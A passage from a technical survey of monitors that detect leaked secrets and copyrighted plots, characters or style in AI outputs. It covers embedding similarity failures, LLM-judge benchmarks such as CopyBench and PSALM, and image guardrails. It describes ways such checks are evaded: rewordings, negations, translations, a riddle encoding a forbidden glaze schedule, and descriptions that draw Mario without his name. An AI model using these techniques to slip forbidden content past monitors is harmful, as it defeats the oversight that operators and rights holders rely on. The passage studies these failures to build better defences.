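*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared paraphrases with simple negations. One original was the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human annotators rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. Yet eight of nine embedding models scored the negated headline as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally.

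Over the full dataset, the models scored the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time when annotators had rated the two sentences as very similar. For pairs rated as roughly similar, between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher in 52% of cases. Many real leaks probably belong in the second group, since an imperfect rewording can still give a secret away.

The size of the error varies a lot between models. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, three embedding models gave "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" similarity scores of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. Isolated pairs like this one can't be used to estimate error rates.

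Cao also tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. The method works as follows:

1. Take a set of sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation.
2. For each number in the embedding, calculate how much it helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation.
3. Give the helpful numbers more weight when calculating cosine similarity.

This raised average accuracy on very similar pairs from 77% to 82%, and agreement with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point. As with Frias's repairs, most of the improvement disappeared on different text. On a harder benchmark that combines negations with opposites, the same weights raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%. Weights learned from just 200 examples of that benchmark raised it from 59.2% to 73.7%.

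### One forbidden sentence in a long answer

A long output raises a different problem, because a single embedding has to represent all of it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, analysed a simplified case in which the embedding of a text is the average of its sentences' embeddings. Suppose the text has *k* sentences and the average cosine similarity between two of them is *s*. Their theorem then implies that the average similarity between the whole text and one of its sentences is

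√((1 + (*k* − 1)*s*) / *k*).

Ten sentences on the same subject, with *s* = 0.8, give a score of 0.91. A hundred give 0.90, so length alone barely lowers the score. When the sentences are unrelated (*s* = 0), ten give 0.32 and a hundred give 0.10.

These are averages, and a secret that differs from everything around it scores lower. Suppose nine sentences of a travel article have a similarity of 0.8 with one another, and the tenth is the glaze instruction, with a similarity of 0 to the rest. The similarity between the article and the instruction is only 0.12, although the article contains the instruction word for word.

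Real embedding models process the whole text together instead of averaging the embeddings of its sentences. Gao and colleagues therefore joined sentences in groups of ten and embedded each group as one text. As the theorem predicts, the more varied the sentences were, the further the text's embedding was from their individual embeddings (rank correlation 0.88).

*Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on retrieval. In one task, a model has to find the document that contains a particular short passage. With documents of 4,000 tokens, one embedding for the whole document worked as well as embedding it in chunks. At 32,000 tokens, the success rate fell to 0.08 with a single embedding but stayed above 0.64 with chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens.

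Lyu and colleagues still averaged the chunks into one embedding at the end, so much of the loss seems to happen while the model processes a long text, before any averaging. With chunks of only 128 tokens, the average result across all tasks was slightly worse than with no chunking, probably because each chunk had lost its context. A monitor that scores each chunk separately can keep the highest score instead of averaging the embeddings. Lyu and colleagues used this highest score as the baseline for measuring how much an averaged embedding loses.

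### Translations

A user can also ask for the forbidden content in another language. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) examines embeddings from language models that had no extra training for the purpose. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence in the same language with a different meaning scored higher than the correct translation. According to *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026), only models trained on translated pairs or for semantic similarity reliably place translations close together.

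Even multilingual models produce very different similarity scores for sentences and their translations. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a multilingual moderation system, reports the average similarity between English sentences and their translations. With the model embed-multilingual-v3.0, the average was 0.81 for Malay, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.70 for Tamil. With embed-v4.0, it was 0.65, 0.66 and 0.35. At a threshold of 0.6, a Tamil translation with the average score would count as a match with the first model but not with the second.

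A model can also find translations and still favour text in the query's language. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports that multilingual-E5 did comparatively well at retrieval across languages but was almost as biased towards the query's language as a keyword search.

For whole books, the scores of translations and unrelated works overlap. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) stored English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They took pairs of sentences from ten translations of stored books and from ten books outside the collection, and measured their cosine distance to their nearest neighbours in the store. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a copy should score low.

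| Book | In the store? | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| *The First Men in the Moon*, in Spanish | Yes, in English | 0.300 |
| *The First Men in the Moon*, in Russian | Yes, in English | 0.472 |
| *The First Men in the Moon*, in French | Yes, in English | 0.494 |
| *The Burning of Chelsea* | No | 0.495 |
| *Pride and Prejudice*, in French | Yes, in English | 0.557 |
| *The Bungalow Mystery* | No | 0.578 |

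The same novel scored 0.300 in Spanish and 0.494 in French. The French score was only 0.001 away from that of *The Burning of Chelsea*, a book that had no original in the store. The best threshold lay between those two scores, and it still classed three of the ten translations as new books. An operator could reduce this problem by translating each output into the language of the store before scoring it, though this would take extra time and introduce translation errors.

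### What a single embedding can hold

Some of these failures might disappear with better training, but others could follow from representing a text by one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of the second kind. Suppose a search system stores *n* documents as embeddings with *d* numbers each. For every possible set of *k* documents, there must be some query that ranks exactly those *k* at the top, with a gap of at least 2γ between their scores and all the others. Then

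C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. The proof relies on the fact that each set needs its own query embedding. Two queries that retrieve different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into *d* dimensions.

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the embeddings need at least 12 numbers if *k* is 2, and 425 if *k* is 100. If a monitor only has to find the closest protected item, *k* is 1 and the minimum is 6. Typical embeddings are far longer than that, so this theorem does not explain why monitors miss rewordings.

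However, real models do much worse than the theorem requires. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short descriptions of what imaginary people like and questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into their top 100. A keyword search was nearly perfect. On a smaller version with 46 descriptions, though, its score dropped by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 descriptions and the questions together, and it answered every question correctly in the version without synonyms.

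In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) located the difficulty in embedding the query. They took documents that a model had already embedded and calculated the best possible query embedding for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal embeddings found at least 95% of the correct documents, while those that real models produced mostly found less than half. This suggests that a monitor's stored embeddings may be adequate, and that the usual failure is embedding a new output in the wrong place.

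Even after fine-tuning on part of LIMIT, a large embedding model still found only 6.8% of the right answers to new questions, though it found all of them for the questions it had trained on. A multi-vector model, which keeps a separate embedding for every token, found 99.8%. It compares two texts by matching each token of one with the most similar token of the other, then adding up or averaging the similarity scores.

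Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that this advantage is unavoidable for some searches. These searches combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. As the number of conditions grows, single embeddings need exponentially more numbers to rank every correct document above every incorrect one, but multi-vector embeddings don't. On their test with 50,000 shopping products, multi-vector models still did about twice as well as single-embedding models after fine-tuning.

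The workshop's rule for the glaze forbids any output that gives both the temperature (in Celsius, Fahrenheit or as a description) and the time (in minutes, hours or as a fraction). The exponential growth hardly matters with only two conditions, but it could become a problem for a guide with dozens of linked elements. A multi-vector model would probably still give the reversed instruction a high score, since every word of the original has a match in it.

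### Is the meaning missing, or does the score ignore it?

Researchers disagree about why similarity scores fail. One explanation is that embeddings do not represent features such as negation at all. Another is that embeddings do represent these features, but cosine similarity gives them too little weight. If the second explanation is right, an operator could keep the same embeddings and change only how the monitor compares them.

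Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, offers the strongest evidence for the second explanation. Using sentences from film reviews, Moghadasi found that a simple classifier could tell from the embedding whether a sentence was positive or negative with up to 91.3% accuracy. But across eleven models, the similarity score for two sentences with the same attitude was on average only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than for two with opposite attitudes. In the four models for which Moghadasi gives the figure, the difference between positive and negative accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation in the embeddings, much less than subject matter did.

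A small additional network, trained on 4,000 labelled sentences, made similarity scores depend much more on attitude. But its compact version reduced agreement with human ratings of general similarity by 38 to 41 points. A version that kept the original embedding alongside the new one reduced agreement by 2.4 to 12 points.

Other studies also find that embeddings contain information that similarity scores can miss. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) identifies 13 numbers in the embeddings of BERT, an older language model, that negation strongly affects. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which examines models that match text with images, adding "not" shifted the text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but using that shift to rank images gave an AUROC of only 0.70. In *LionGuard 2*, an OpenAI model placed Malay and Tamil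 translations further from the English than two rival models did, but a classifier of harmful text worked best with the OpenAI model's embeddings.

Frias's matched pairs show that some embeddings do represent reversals. With the strongest models, plain cosine similarity could distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. The results for the weaker models are ambiguous, because Frias did not train a classifier on their embeddings to test whether they also represent the difference.

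The pairs also show that replacing the threshold is not enough. When Frias ranked pairs by similarity and took the highest, with no threshold, between 20% and 40% of the selected pairs were wrong. A monitor receives close reversals and distant rewordings rather than matched pairs, and for those inputs wording affects the score much more than the meaning the model has captured.

Reading out the missing information is also difficult because a monitor has to detect any change that matters, whether to a number, a role or an obligation. Moghadasi's classifier detects only one property, which the designer chose in advance. A classifier for negation would miss a change from 900 to 700. A model that processes both texts together might detect it, as Gemini's perfect score on the small version of LIMIT suggests. But the contradiction detector that Frias tried also processes both texts together, and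 it did no better than chance on held-out text.

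## Benchmarks and AI judges for copied plots, characters and style

A cosine score reduces everything two stories share to a single number. Courts compare particular elements, such as events and characters, and several research teams have built tests that do the same. In most of these tests, a language model answers a separate question about each element.

### Counting events and names

CopyBench was, as far as Chen and colleagues knew, the first benchmark of non-literal copying in text that language models write. Its test of plots and characters covers 118 copyrighted novels that have a CliffsNotes study guide, and works as follows:

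1. GPT-4 extracts the key events from the guide's plot summary, which a person wrote. For *To Kill a Mockingbird*, one is that Atticus agrees to defend Tom Robinson. GPT-4 also lists the characters (nine per book on average) with their first names, surnames and aliases.
2. The model under test receives one of the first five events as the beginning of a story and has to write an original story from there. Five beginnings per novel and three wordings of the request give 1,770 prompts.
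3. The researchers cut the finished story into segments of 128 tokens, because the judge, Flan-T5-XL, can only read short texts. An event counts if the judge finds it in any segment.
4. A program searches the story for the characters' names. It ignores characters whom the prompt already named.
5. The story counts as copying the characters if it names more than three of them, whereas the threshold for plots is more than five events.

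To check the judge, annotators read 82 of the stories and marked which events occurred. The judge's recall was 0.87, but its precision was only 0.68. The search for names was much more reliable, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.95.

The judge's overall accuracy was 89%. Together with the other two figures, this implies that it wrongly marked about one in ten absent events as present. At that rate, a completely original story would get about two false matches on the average list of nineteen events, so it makes sense to require more than one or two matches. The rate may be lower for ordinary stories, because the researchers deliberately gave the annotators many high-scoring ones.

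But a fixed count can miss an obvious copy. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the model starts from Atticus's appointment as Tom's lawyer and retells the trial, the guilty verdict and Tom's death. The story contains only four of the listed events, so it does not count as a copied plot. It does not count as copying characters either, because the prompt had already named the important ones. Another story, a vague childhood memoir with one listed event, counts as copying characters because it mentions Atticus, Jem, Dill and Tom.

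CopyBench would probably also miss the space-station version of the lighthouse story. That version shares no character names with the original, and the events on such a list usually mention people by name. A judge checking for "Pascoe writes to Dunn's wife in Dunn's handwriting" is unlikely to find it in a story about a technician and a voice message.

### Copying that a verbatim filter leaves in place

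The table shows how often some of the models copied. The figures come from the benchmark's results tables, which differ in places from the paper's abstract and text.

| Model | Literal copying | Copied plots | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama3-70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama3-70B, told not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
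| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

MemFree, the filter that blocks stored word sequences, removed nearly all literal copying from Llama3-70B's output but hardly affected the copying of plots and characters, even though its store for that test contained the text of the novels. Asking the model not to copy protected works had little effect on either kind of copying.

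Training models to follow instructions had mixed effects on copying. Llama3-70B-Instruct did far less copying of every kind than its base model. With Mixtral-8x7B, the same kind of training cut literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1% but raised plot copying from 1.3% to 2.0%. GPT-4-Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5-Turbo but more than twice as many plots. A test of verbatim copying alone would have shown an improvement in both the Mixtral and GPT comparisons.

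These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Literal copying has been measured more recently. According to Holistic News' *AI Caught Red-Handed*, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and got Claude to reproduce entire books with up to 95.8% accuracy. Those models are no longer current either, and nobody seems to have published comparable rates of plot and character copying for 2026 models.

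### Comparing plots without the names

To catch a plot copied into a new setting, a judge has to ignore names and places. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition for research teams, defines narrative similarity as shared patterns of cause and progression rather than shared names, objects or places. In one track, a system reads three plot summaries from Wikipedia and decides which of two stories is closer to the third. In the other, it turns each story into an embedding that reflects this similarity. The organisers compare the answers with human judgements.

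The annotation guide in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) divides the comparison of stories into three aspects: abstract theme, course of action and outcome. A story's setting counts only if it strongly influences the events. For example, a story set in a lighthouse and one set on a space station might count as similar even in setting if isolation makes a deception possible in both.

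A monitor could use a system like this to find possible copies, but it would need another way to judge them, because the system shows which of two stories is closer rather than whether either is too close. Theme is also the aspect that copyright protects least. *The Cohens and the Kellys* had much the same theme and outcome as *Abie's Irish Rose*, but the court found no infringement.

AIStorySimilarity (Chun, 2024) scores plot, character and theme separately, using embeddings and a graph of each story's events. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) reports that AIStorySimilarity's plot and character scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.72 and 0.85. This is fairly strong agreement about which pairs are more alike, but the correlation would be the same if every score doubled, so it doesn't provide a threshold for flagging copies.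 The raters also judged similarity rather than infringement.

Tan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Literary Plagiarism in LLMs through the Lens of Copyright Laws*, also measured similarity with a language model, and tested ways to detect copied plots. They prompted a model to produce content from famous books and found the results 78.72% similar to the originals, which they take as confirmation that generative AI can infringe copyright. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated books score on the same measure. It would be strong evidence of copying if two unrelated crime novels scored 10%, but unremarkable if they scored 70%. Because the prompts were crafted to extract the books, the result is useful for stress-testing a monitor but not for estimating how often models copy in ordinary use.

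### PSALM's ten evaluators

Scharrenberg and Sun's own system, PSALM, is much more detailed. It has six evaluators that measure how closely a text follows a source, and four that check for reasons the similarity might be lawful. Three of these cover exceptions in EU copyright law (parody, pastiche and quotation), and the fourth covers stock elements. Each evaluator has five or six sub-questions with different weights.

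| Evaluator | What counts most | What counts least |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Vocabulary, sentence structure | Tone |
| Narrative voice | Point of view, the narrator's distance from the characters | How the narrator addresses the reader |
| Character | Distinctive traits, development, relationships | Roles such as hero or mentor |
| Plot structure | The order and causes of events, the overall architecture | General plot functions |
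| Scene sequence | The content and staging of particular scenes | Standard scene types |
| World-building | Geography, rules such as a system of magic | The world's general logic |
| Parody and satire | Clear reference to the source, noticeable differences | Fair balance with the author's rights |
| Pastiche | Convincing and skilful imitation of style | New content, proportionate borrowing |
| Quotation | An identifiable quotation, a legitimate purpose | Whether the source was already public |
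| Stock elements | Genre conventions, stock characters | Common themes, elements the form requires |

Every evaluator follows the same procedure:

1. A judge model (GPT-5-nano in the experiments) reads the source and the suspected copy together with one sub-question. The question defines what to compare and lists the relevant features. For vocabulary, the judge looks at repetition, word length and formality, and ignores what the words mean.
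2. The judge chooses one of five labels, from "clearly different or opposite" to "identical or near-identical".
3. When it has answered all the sub-questions, the judge receives its answers again with a weight for each. In the writing style evaluator, vocabulary and sentence structure get 20–25% each, and tone gets about 5%. The judge then chooses an overall label and gives its reasons.
4. A program converts the overall label into a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. For the last four evaluators, a high score means a strong excuse rather than a close copy.

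The sub-questions and the verdict form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each answer to the verdict and never loop back, so a reviewer can trace a high score to the answers behind it. The special verdict forms that Sprigman and Hedrick proposed for juries work in a similar way.

The weights are written into the judge's instructions, and no program applies them to its answers. Two runs can therefore produce different verdicts from similar answers. When Scharrenberg and Sun examined some of the errors, they found "weighting noise" given as the cause in the judge's own explanations.

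The evaluators' scores also conflict, because a convincing imitation of an author's style raises both the writing style score, meant to indicate infringement, and the pastiche score, meant to indicate a defence. Copyright does not normally protect style by itself, so a monitor that blocked outputs for writing style alone would block a lot of lawful imitation.

PSALM gives the two texts one overall score for how generic they are and another for how similar their plots are. Unlike Walker's procedure, it does not filter out stock elements before the comparison, so if both scores are high, a reviewer still has to work out whether the shared parts are the generic ones.

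### The space station in the plot evaluator

The plot evaluator has six sub-questions, which the table applies to the opening of the lighthouse story and the one-sentence space-station version. The labels are plausible readings, not the output of a judge model. Scharrenberg and Sun's paper ranks the plot weights without giving percentages, so the weights in the first column are invented to fit that order. The second column shows the weights of an imaginary critic who thinks causes and conflict matter most in a plot.

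| Sub-question | Comparison | Label | Weight | Critic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events and causes | In both, a colleague dies and the survivor impersonates him or her to the spouse | 0.8 | 30% | 50% |
| Architecture | One night with background filled in, against a continuing situation | 0.3 | 25% | 5% |
| Conflict | In both, the spouse must not find out | 0.8 | 15% | 30% |
| Turning points | The original holds back the death until its second sentence, but the copy mentions it at once | 0.3 | 15% | 5% |
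| Treatment of time | Midnight, back to March and on to June, against no dates at all | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| How the threads come together | Both end on a small habit of the dead person, the misspelling or the cough | 0.8 | 5% | 5% |

Multiplying the labels by the first set of weights gives 0.52, which is nearest to "moderately similar". The critic's weights give 0.71, which is nearest to "very similar". If a monitor flagged text with an overall label of "very similar", the same answers would pass under the first set of weights and be flagged under the critic's.

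The other evaluators would probably give this version low scores, since its world is completely different and it shares none of the wording. Averaging the scores would hide a transposed plot, which almost by definition scores high on plot and low on world-building. A monitor should check each similarity score separately and escalate if any one is high.

PSALM is also too slow to run on everything, because a full comparison of two texts involves 58 sub-questions and ten verdicts. The experiments always gave the judge the source passage to compare, but a monitor with a thousand protected novels would first need a fast search to find the right passage. Judging by the controlled tests of embeddings, that search is likely to miss some of the thoroughly reworded copies that PSALM is meant to catch.

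### How PSALM did on constructed pairs

Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM on 50 pairs of short passages, with five pairs for each evaluator, one for each label. They wrote or selected a source passage of 150–300 words for each pair and altered it to produce the intended degree of similarity. A near-identical pair might differ only in the characters' names or the setting, while a "moderately similar" pair kept about half of the relevant features. Reviewers checked the pairs and revised any that were ambiguous.

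The judge scored every pair five times, which made 250 runs. An evaluator passed if at least 80% of its scores were within 0.2 of the intended score and its average error was at most 0.15. All ten passed. The lowest share of scores within 0.2 was 92%, and the largest average error was 0.056. The character and pastiche evaluators had the largest errors.

A tolerance of 0.2 is generous on this scale because a wrong label can count as a success. "Somewhat different" (0.3) and "moderately similar" (0.5) are only 0.2 apart, as are "very similar" (0.8) and "near-identical" (1). The judge chose the intended label in 211 of the 250 runs (84%). It was off by 0.2 in 26 runs and by more than 0.2 in the other 13.

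The errors were concentrated in the cases where a monitor would have to decide whether to act. The judge always scored clearly different pairs 0. The published averages and error descriptions imply that, if a monitor acted on scores of 0.8 and above, the six similarity evaluators would have missed the "very similar" pairs in 7 of 30 runs and raised one false alarm in the 90 runs on less similar pairs. There were only six "very similar" pairs, each scored five times, which is far too few to estimate recall. The results do suggest that a monitor should escalate at 0.5 rather than 0.8.

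The protocol allowed the authors to rewrite the prompts of any evaluator that failed and run the validation again. The paper does not make clear whether they had to. If they did, the scores may be too favourable, as the first scores for Frias's repairs were.

### Models that learned whole passages

The main experiment tested whether a model can still copy an author's style and plots after it has stopped copying the words. Scharrenberg and Sun translated passages from pre-1900 works by eleven Dutch authors into English and modern Dutch, and paired each passage with a request for a scene like it. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on about 500 of these pairs. They then used Negative Preference Optimisation, which trains a model to make chosen texts less likely, to make it unlearn about 130 of them.

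The table gives the English model's average scores on the passages it later had to unlearn. "Word overlap" combines exact matches with two standard measures of shared word sequences.

| Measure | Before training | After training | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 | 1.00 | No exact matches, other measures about 0.15–0.20 |
| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | About 0.25–0.35 |
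| Plot, character, scenes and world | 0.21 | 0.99 | About 0.15–0.35 |
| Exceptions and stock elements | 0.21 | 0.25 | Small changes |

In the middle column, nearly every output of the trained model was an exact copy of the passage, and a copy has the same plot and style as its source. That column therefore does not support Scharrenberg and Sun's conclusion that training caused "systematic stylistic appropriation" that went well beyond verbatim memorisation. A simple verbatim filter would have caught almost all of these outputs without PSALM.

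The unlearned model is a better test, since it no longer produced exact copies of these passages. Its average scores for style and plot were low, but a few outputs scored "very similar" or "near-identical", especially on characters and world-building. A monitor for non-literal copying should catch those outputs. Someone should read them to check whether they retell the originals, because the score alone cannot show this.

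It is less certain that the unlearned model still carried more of the authors' style than the original model had. Before any training, the English model's style score was 0.18 on the passages it would later unlearn and 0.30 on the ones it would keep, a gap as large as the effect supposedly left after unlearning. Scharrenberg and Sun also report that no unlearned model was statistically equivalent to its original, but the table they cite compares the unlearned models with the trained ones. They say in one place that the original models were given vaguer prompts than the others, and in another that the comparisons used identical prompts. If the prompts differed, some of the remaining similarity may come from prompts that mentioned the books' characters and events.

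Letting a legal exception such as quotation cancel out similarity is risky. After training, the quotation score rose from near zero to between a third and a half of the maximum, because the judge treated verbatim fragments as quotations even though they were not intended as such. A monitor that subtracted the quotation score from the similarity score would therefore be more lenient towards a text because it copied word for word. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge the underlying problem that a strong answer to one sub-question can make up for the absence of something the law requires. A monitor could avoid this with fixed conditions, for example by ignoring the quotation score unless the output names its source.

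### Predicting a copy before the model writes

*ISACL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop copying before a language model produces its first word. It trains a small classifier on the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt, to predict whether the continuation will copy a book. In one version, the classifier also receives an embedding of the text that follows the prompt in the book.

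The researchers let the model continue passages from novels and used ROUGE-L, the score that CopyBench uses for literal copying, to measure the overlap with the real text. They labelled the top 30% of continuations as leaks and the bottom 30% as safe, and discarded the rest. With Llama-3.1-70B and the reference text, the classifier was right 94.5% of the time. It took about 0.14 seconds, whereas generating the text and then comparing it took 1.7 seconds.

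A real monitor can't discard uncertain cases, so its accuracy would be lower. The result is still impressive for the intended use, which is to catch verbatim copies with little compute before the model generates them.

The same approach failed on copied plots and characters. On CopyBench's material for non-literal copying, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 47% to 63%, depending on the prompt and the reference text. Guessing would get about 50%, because half of the examples were leaks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of comparing paraphrases with their source. The labels may also have contributed, since the table of results describes the examples as split by ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to predict word overlap even if the internal states did contain information about the plot.

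The study also compared the classifier with an LLM judge, which got only 50–65% right on literal copying. Like the classifier, this judge had to predict the copying from the prompt before any text existed, so its score doesn't count against judges such as PSALM's.

### Hand-set weights and home-made tests

The strongest criticism of PSALM is that Scharrenberg and Sun wrote both the scoring rules and the test. They chose the weights by hand from their reading of case law and literary theory, and also decided what score each validation pair should get. The validation therefore shows that GPT-5-nano can follow their instructions fairly consistently, but not that a court or a copyright lawyer would agree with the scores.

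The legal basis of PSALM's evaluators is also open to argument. PSALM is meant to apply EU law, but it justifies the plot weights and the stock-elements evaluator largely with American cases such as *Nichols*. Each evaluator ends by rating the overall degree of similarity, whereas under the EU court's 2025 furniture ruling the test is whether the creative elements of the original are recognisable in the copy.

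Scharrenberg and Sun accept most of this. They describe the weights as heuristic, call for validation by legal experts, and present the scores as information for human reviewers rather than as verdicts. They also argue that explicit weights have an advantage over an unexplained impression because critics can inspect and change them. This is a good defence of PSALM as a tool for auditors. An auditor comparing two versions of a model can learn something from a large change in the scores even if the scale is imperfect, and can read the most similar outputs before drawing a conclusion.

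The defence works less well for an output monitor, which passes most outputs without showing them to anyone. People review only the texts that score high enough to be flagged. They can improve precision by removing false alarms, but they will never see a disguised copy that the monitor scores at 0.3.

An operator could depend less on hand-set weights by having a program calculate the overall score from the judge's labels under many plausible sets of weights. The program could then escalate any output whose verdict changes between sets, as the space-station version's did. This would not correct errors in the labels themselves.

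Courts may soon have to consider how far to trust AI judges. Mealey's reports in *Authors* (2026) that authors in a California copyright case are relying on an expert who used a language model to test whether an AI model had memorised authors' styles and works. In August they asked the court not to exclude his opinion, arguing that his method easily met the standard for admission. Admitting it would mean only that the method is sound enough to be heard as evidence, not that its scores are accurate.

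No AI judge of literary similarity appears to have been tested against real verdicts or a panel of copyright lawyers. The research Scharrenberg and Sun cite to support AI judges covers other tasks, such as rating chatbot answers and spotting fallacies in legal arguments. Famous cases alone would not make a proper test, because a language model was probably trained on the opinions and may have memorised the outcomes, such as the plaintiff's loss in *Nichols*. Testers could use recent or obscure disputes, or ask several lawyers to label new pairs independently. They should not tell the lawyers whether a person or an AI system wrote the suspected copy, since that could influence the labels. Many of the pairs should come from the middle of the scale, where PSALM made its mistakes.

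## Content that is evoked without being named

An AI judge compares stories by elements such as events and character traits, and an evocation contains very few of these. "That summer the post from the rock was as regular as ever, considering" mentions no forgery, widow or dead man, but a reader who knows the lighthouse story will think of all three. Secrets can leak in the same way. "Ten right angles hot, for as many minutes as Noah had days of rain" gives away the glaze schedule of 900 degrees for forty minutes, because ten right angles add up to 900 degrees and the rain lasted forty days.

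Researchers have studied this problem mostly with pictures of famous characters and with hate speech. Pictures are easier to monitor because, even if the user's request only hints at a character such as Mario, the finished picture contains everything a monitor needs to recognise him.

### Drawing Mario without his name

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested image and video models on 50 well-known characters from 18 studios. The open model Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 when the prompt was just the character's name, and about 24 when it was a 60-word description without the name. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named a character but drew some of the same characters from descriptions.

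The most effective keywords were those that often appear beside the character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. Five of them worked almost as well as a full description. The model has apparently learned to associate ordinary words with particular characters, so a user can generate an image of Mario unintentionally.

To count the characters, He and colleagues showed each picture to GPT-4V, a model that reads images, and asked whether it contained any copyrighted character. Six of the authors also labelled 200 pictures, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority vote on 82.5%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

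κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement was about 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.65. Kappa among the authors was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so the detector agreed with them only slightly less than they agreed with each other.

They then tried two defences on Playground. The first used GPT-4 to rewrite the prompt to avoid copyrighted characters, as DALL·E does. The second added a negative prompt, a list of things the image model should avoid. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that the detector still found.

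| Prompt | No negative prompt | Character's name as negative prompt | Name and ten keywords as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt often fails on its own because it can replace a name with a description. The rewritten prompt for Mario described a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Combining both defences worked much better, and the pictures still showed the general subject, such as a cartoon mouse, at least as well as before.

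A negative prompt works only if the system knows which character to avoid. A language model that checked prompts for this purpose caught 94% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary prompts. If one request in a thousand described a protected character, there would be about 35 false alarms for every correct flag. That rate would be unacceptable for a monitor that blocks, but it matters much less if a flag only adds a few words to a negative prompt.

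### Newer image models

Newer image models can still produce characters, celebrities and logos that the prompt doesn't name. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested fourteen models in March 2026 on 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Three commercial models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of prompts that included the name. When the name was left out, the fourteen models refused 7–8% of prompts on average, and 27–28% of prompts produced something the detector recognised.

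The detector is the weak point of this study. Hoag and colleagues compared fourteen vision-language models on 14,809 hand-labelled images. The best model had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 of 71.3%, while flagging every image would have given an F1 of about 63%. The published figures imply that the best model caught 86% of the positive images but flagged nearly half of the negative ones.

The detector's false-positive rate must have been lower in the main experiment, where it flagged only about 30% of the images generated from descriptions that didn't name their subject. The difference may be due to the test labels, which recorded whether an image contained one particular character, celebrity or logo, whereas the detector looked for any. If a search for Batman returned a picture of Robin, the detector could correctly flag it and still be marked as wrong.

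An earlier test, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), found the same pattern for five characters, with recall between 0.8 and 1 but precision between 0.4 and 0.65. A good test set therefore needs permitted look-alikes. *InGuard* (2026) includes "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles the robot cat Doraemon, as well as other characters from the same series.

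Keeping studio artwork out of the training data does not stop a model from depicting studio characters either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man and Darth Vader generated by a model trained only on Creative Commons photographs, which presumably include costumes and toys.

Recognising a character is not enough to determine whether a picture infringes copyright. When He and colleagues wrote their paper, the original Mickey Mouse was out of US copyright, but the later version with white gloves was not. A detector that only outputs "Mickey Mouse" does not distinguish between the two versions.

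### Hate speech without hateful words

Text can be harder to monitor because the forbidden meaning may not be in the output. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from US hate groups and their followers and removed those with openly abusive words. Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate.

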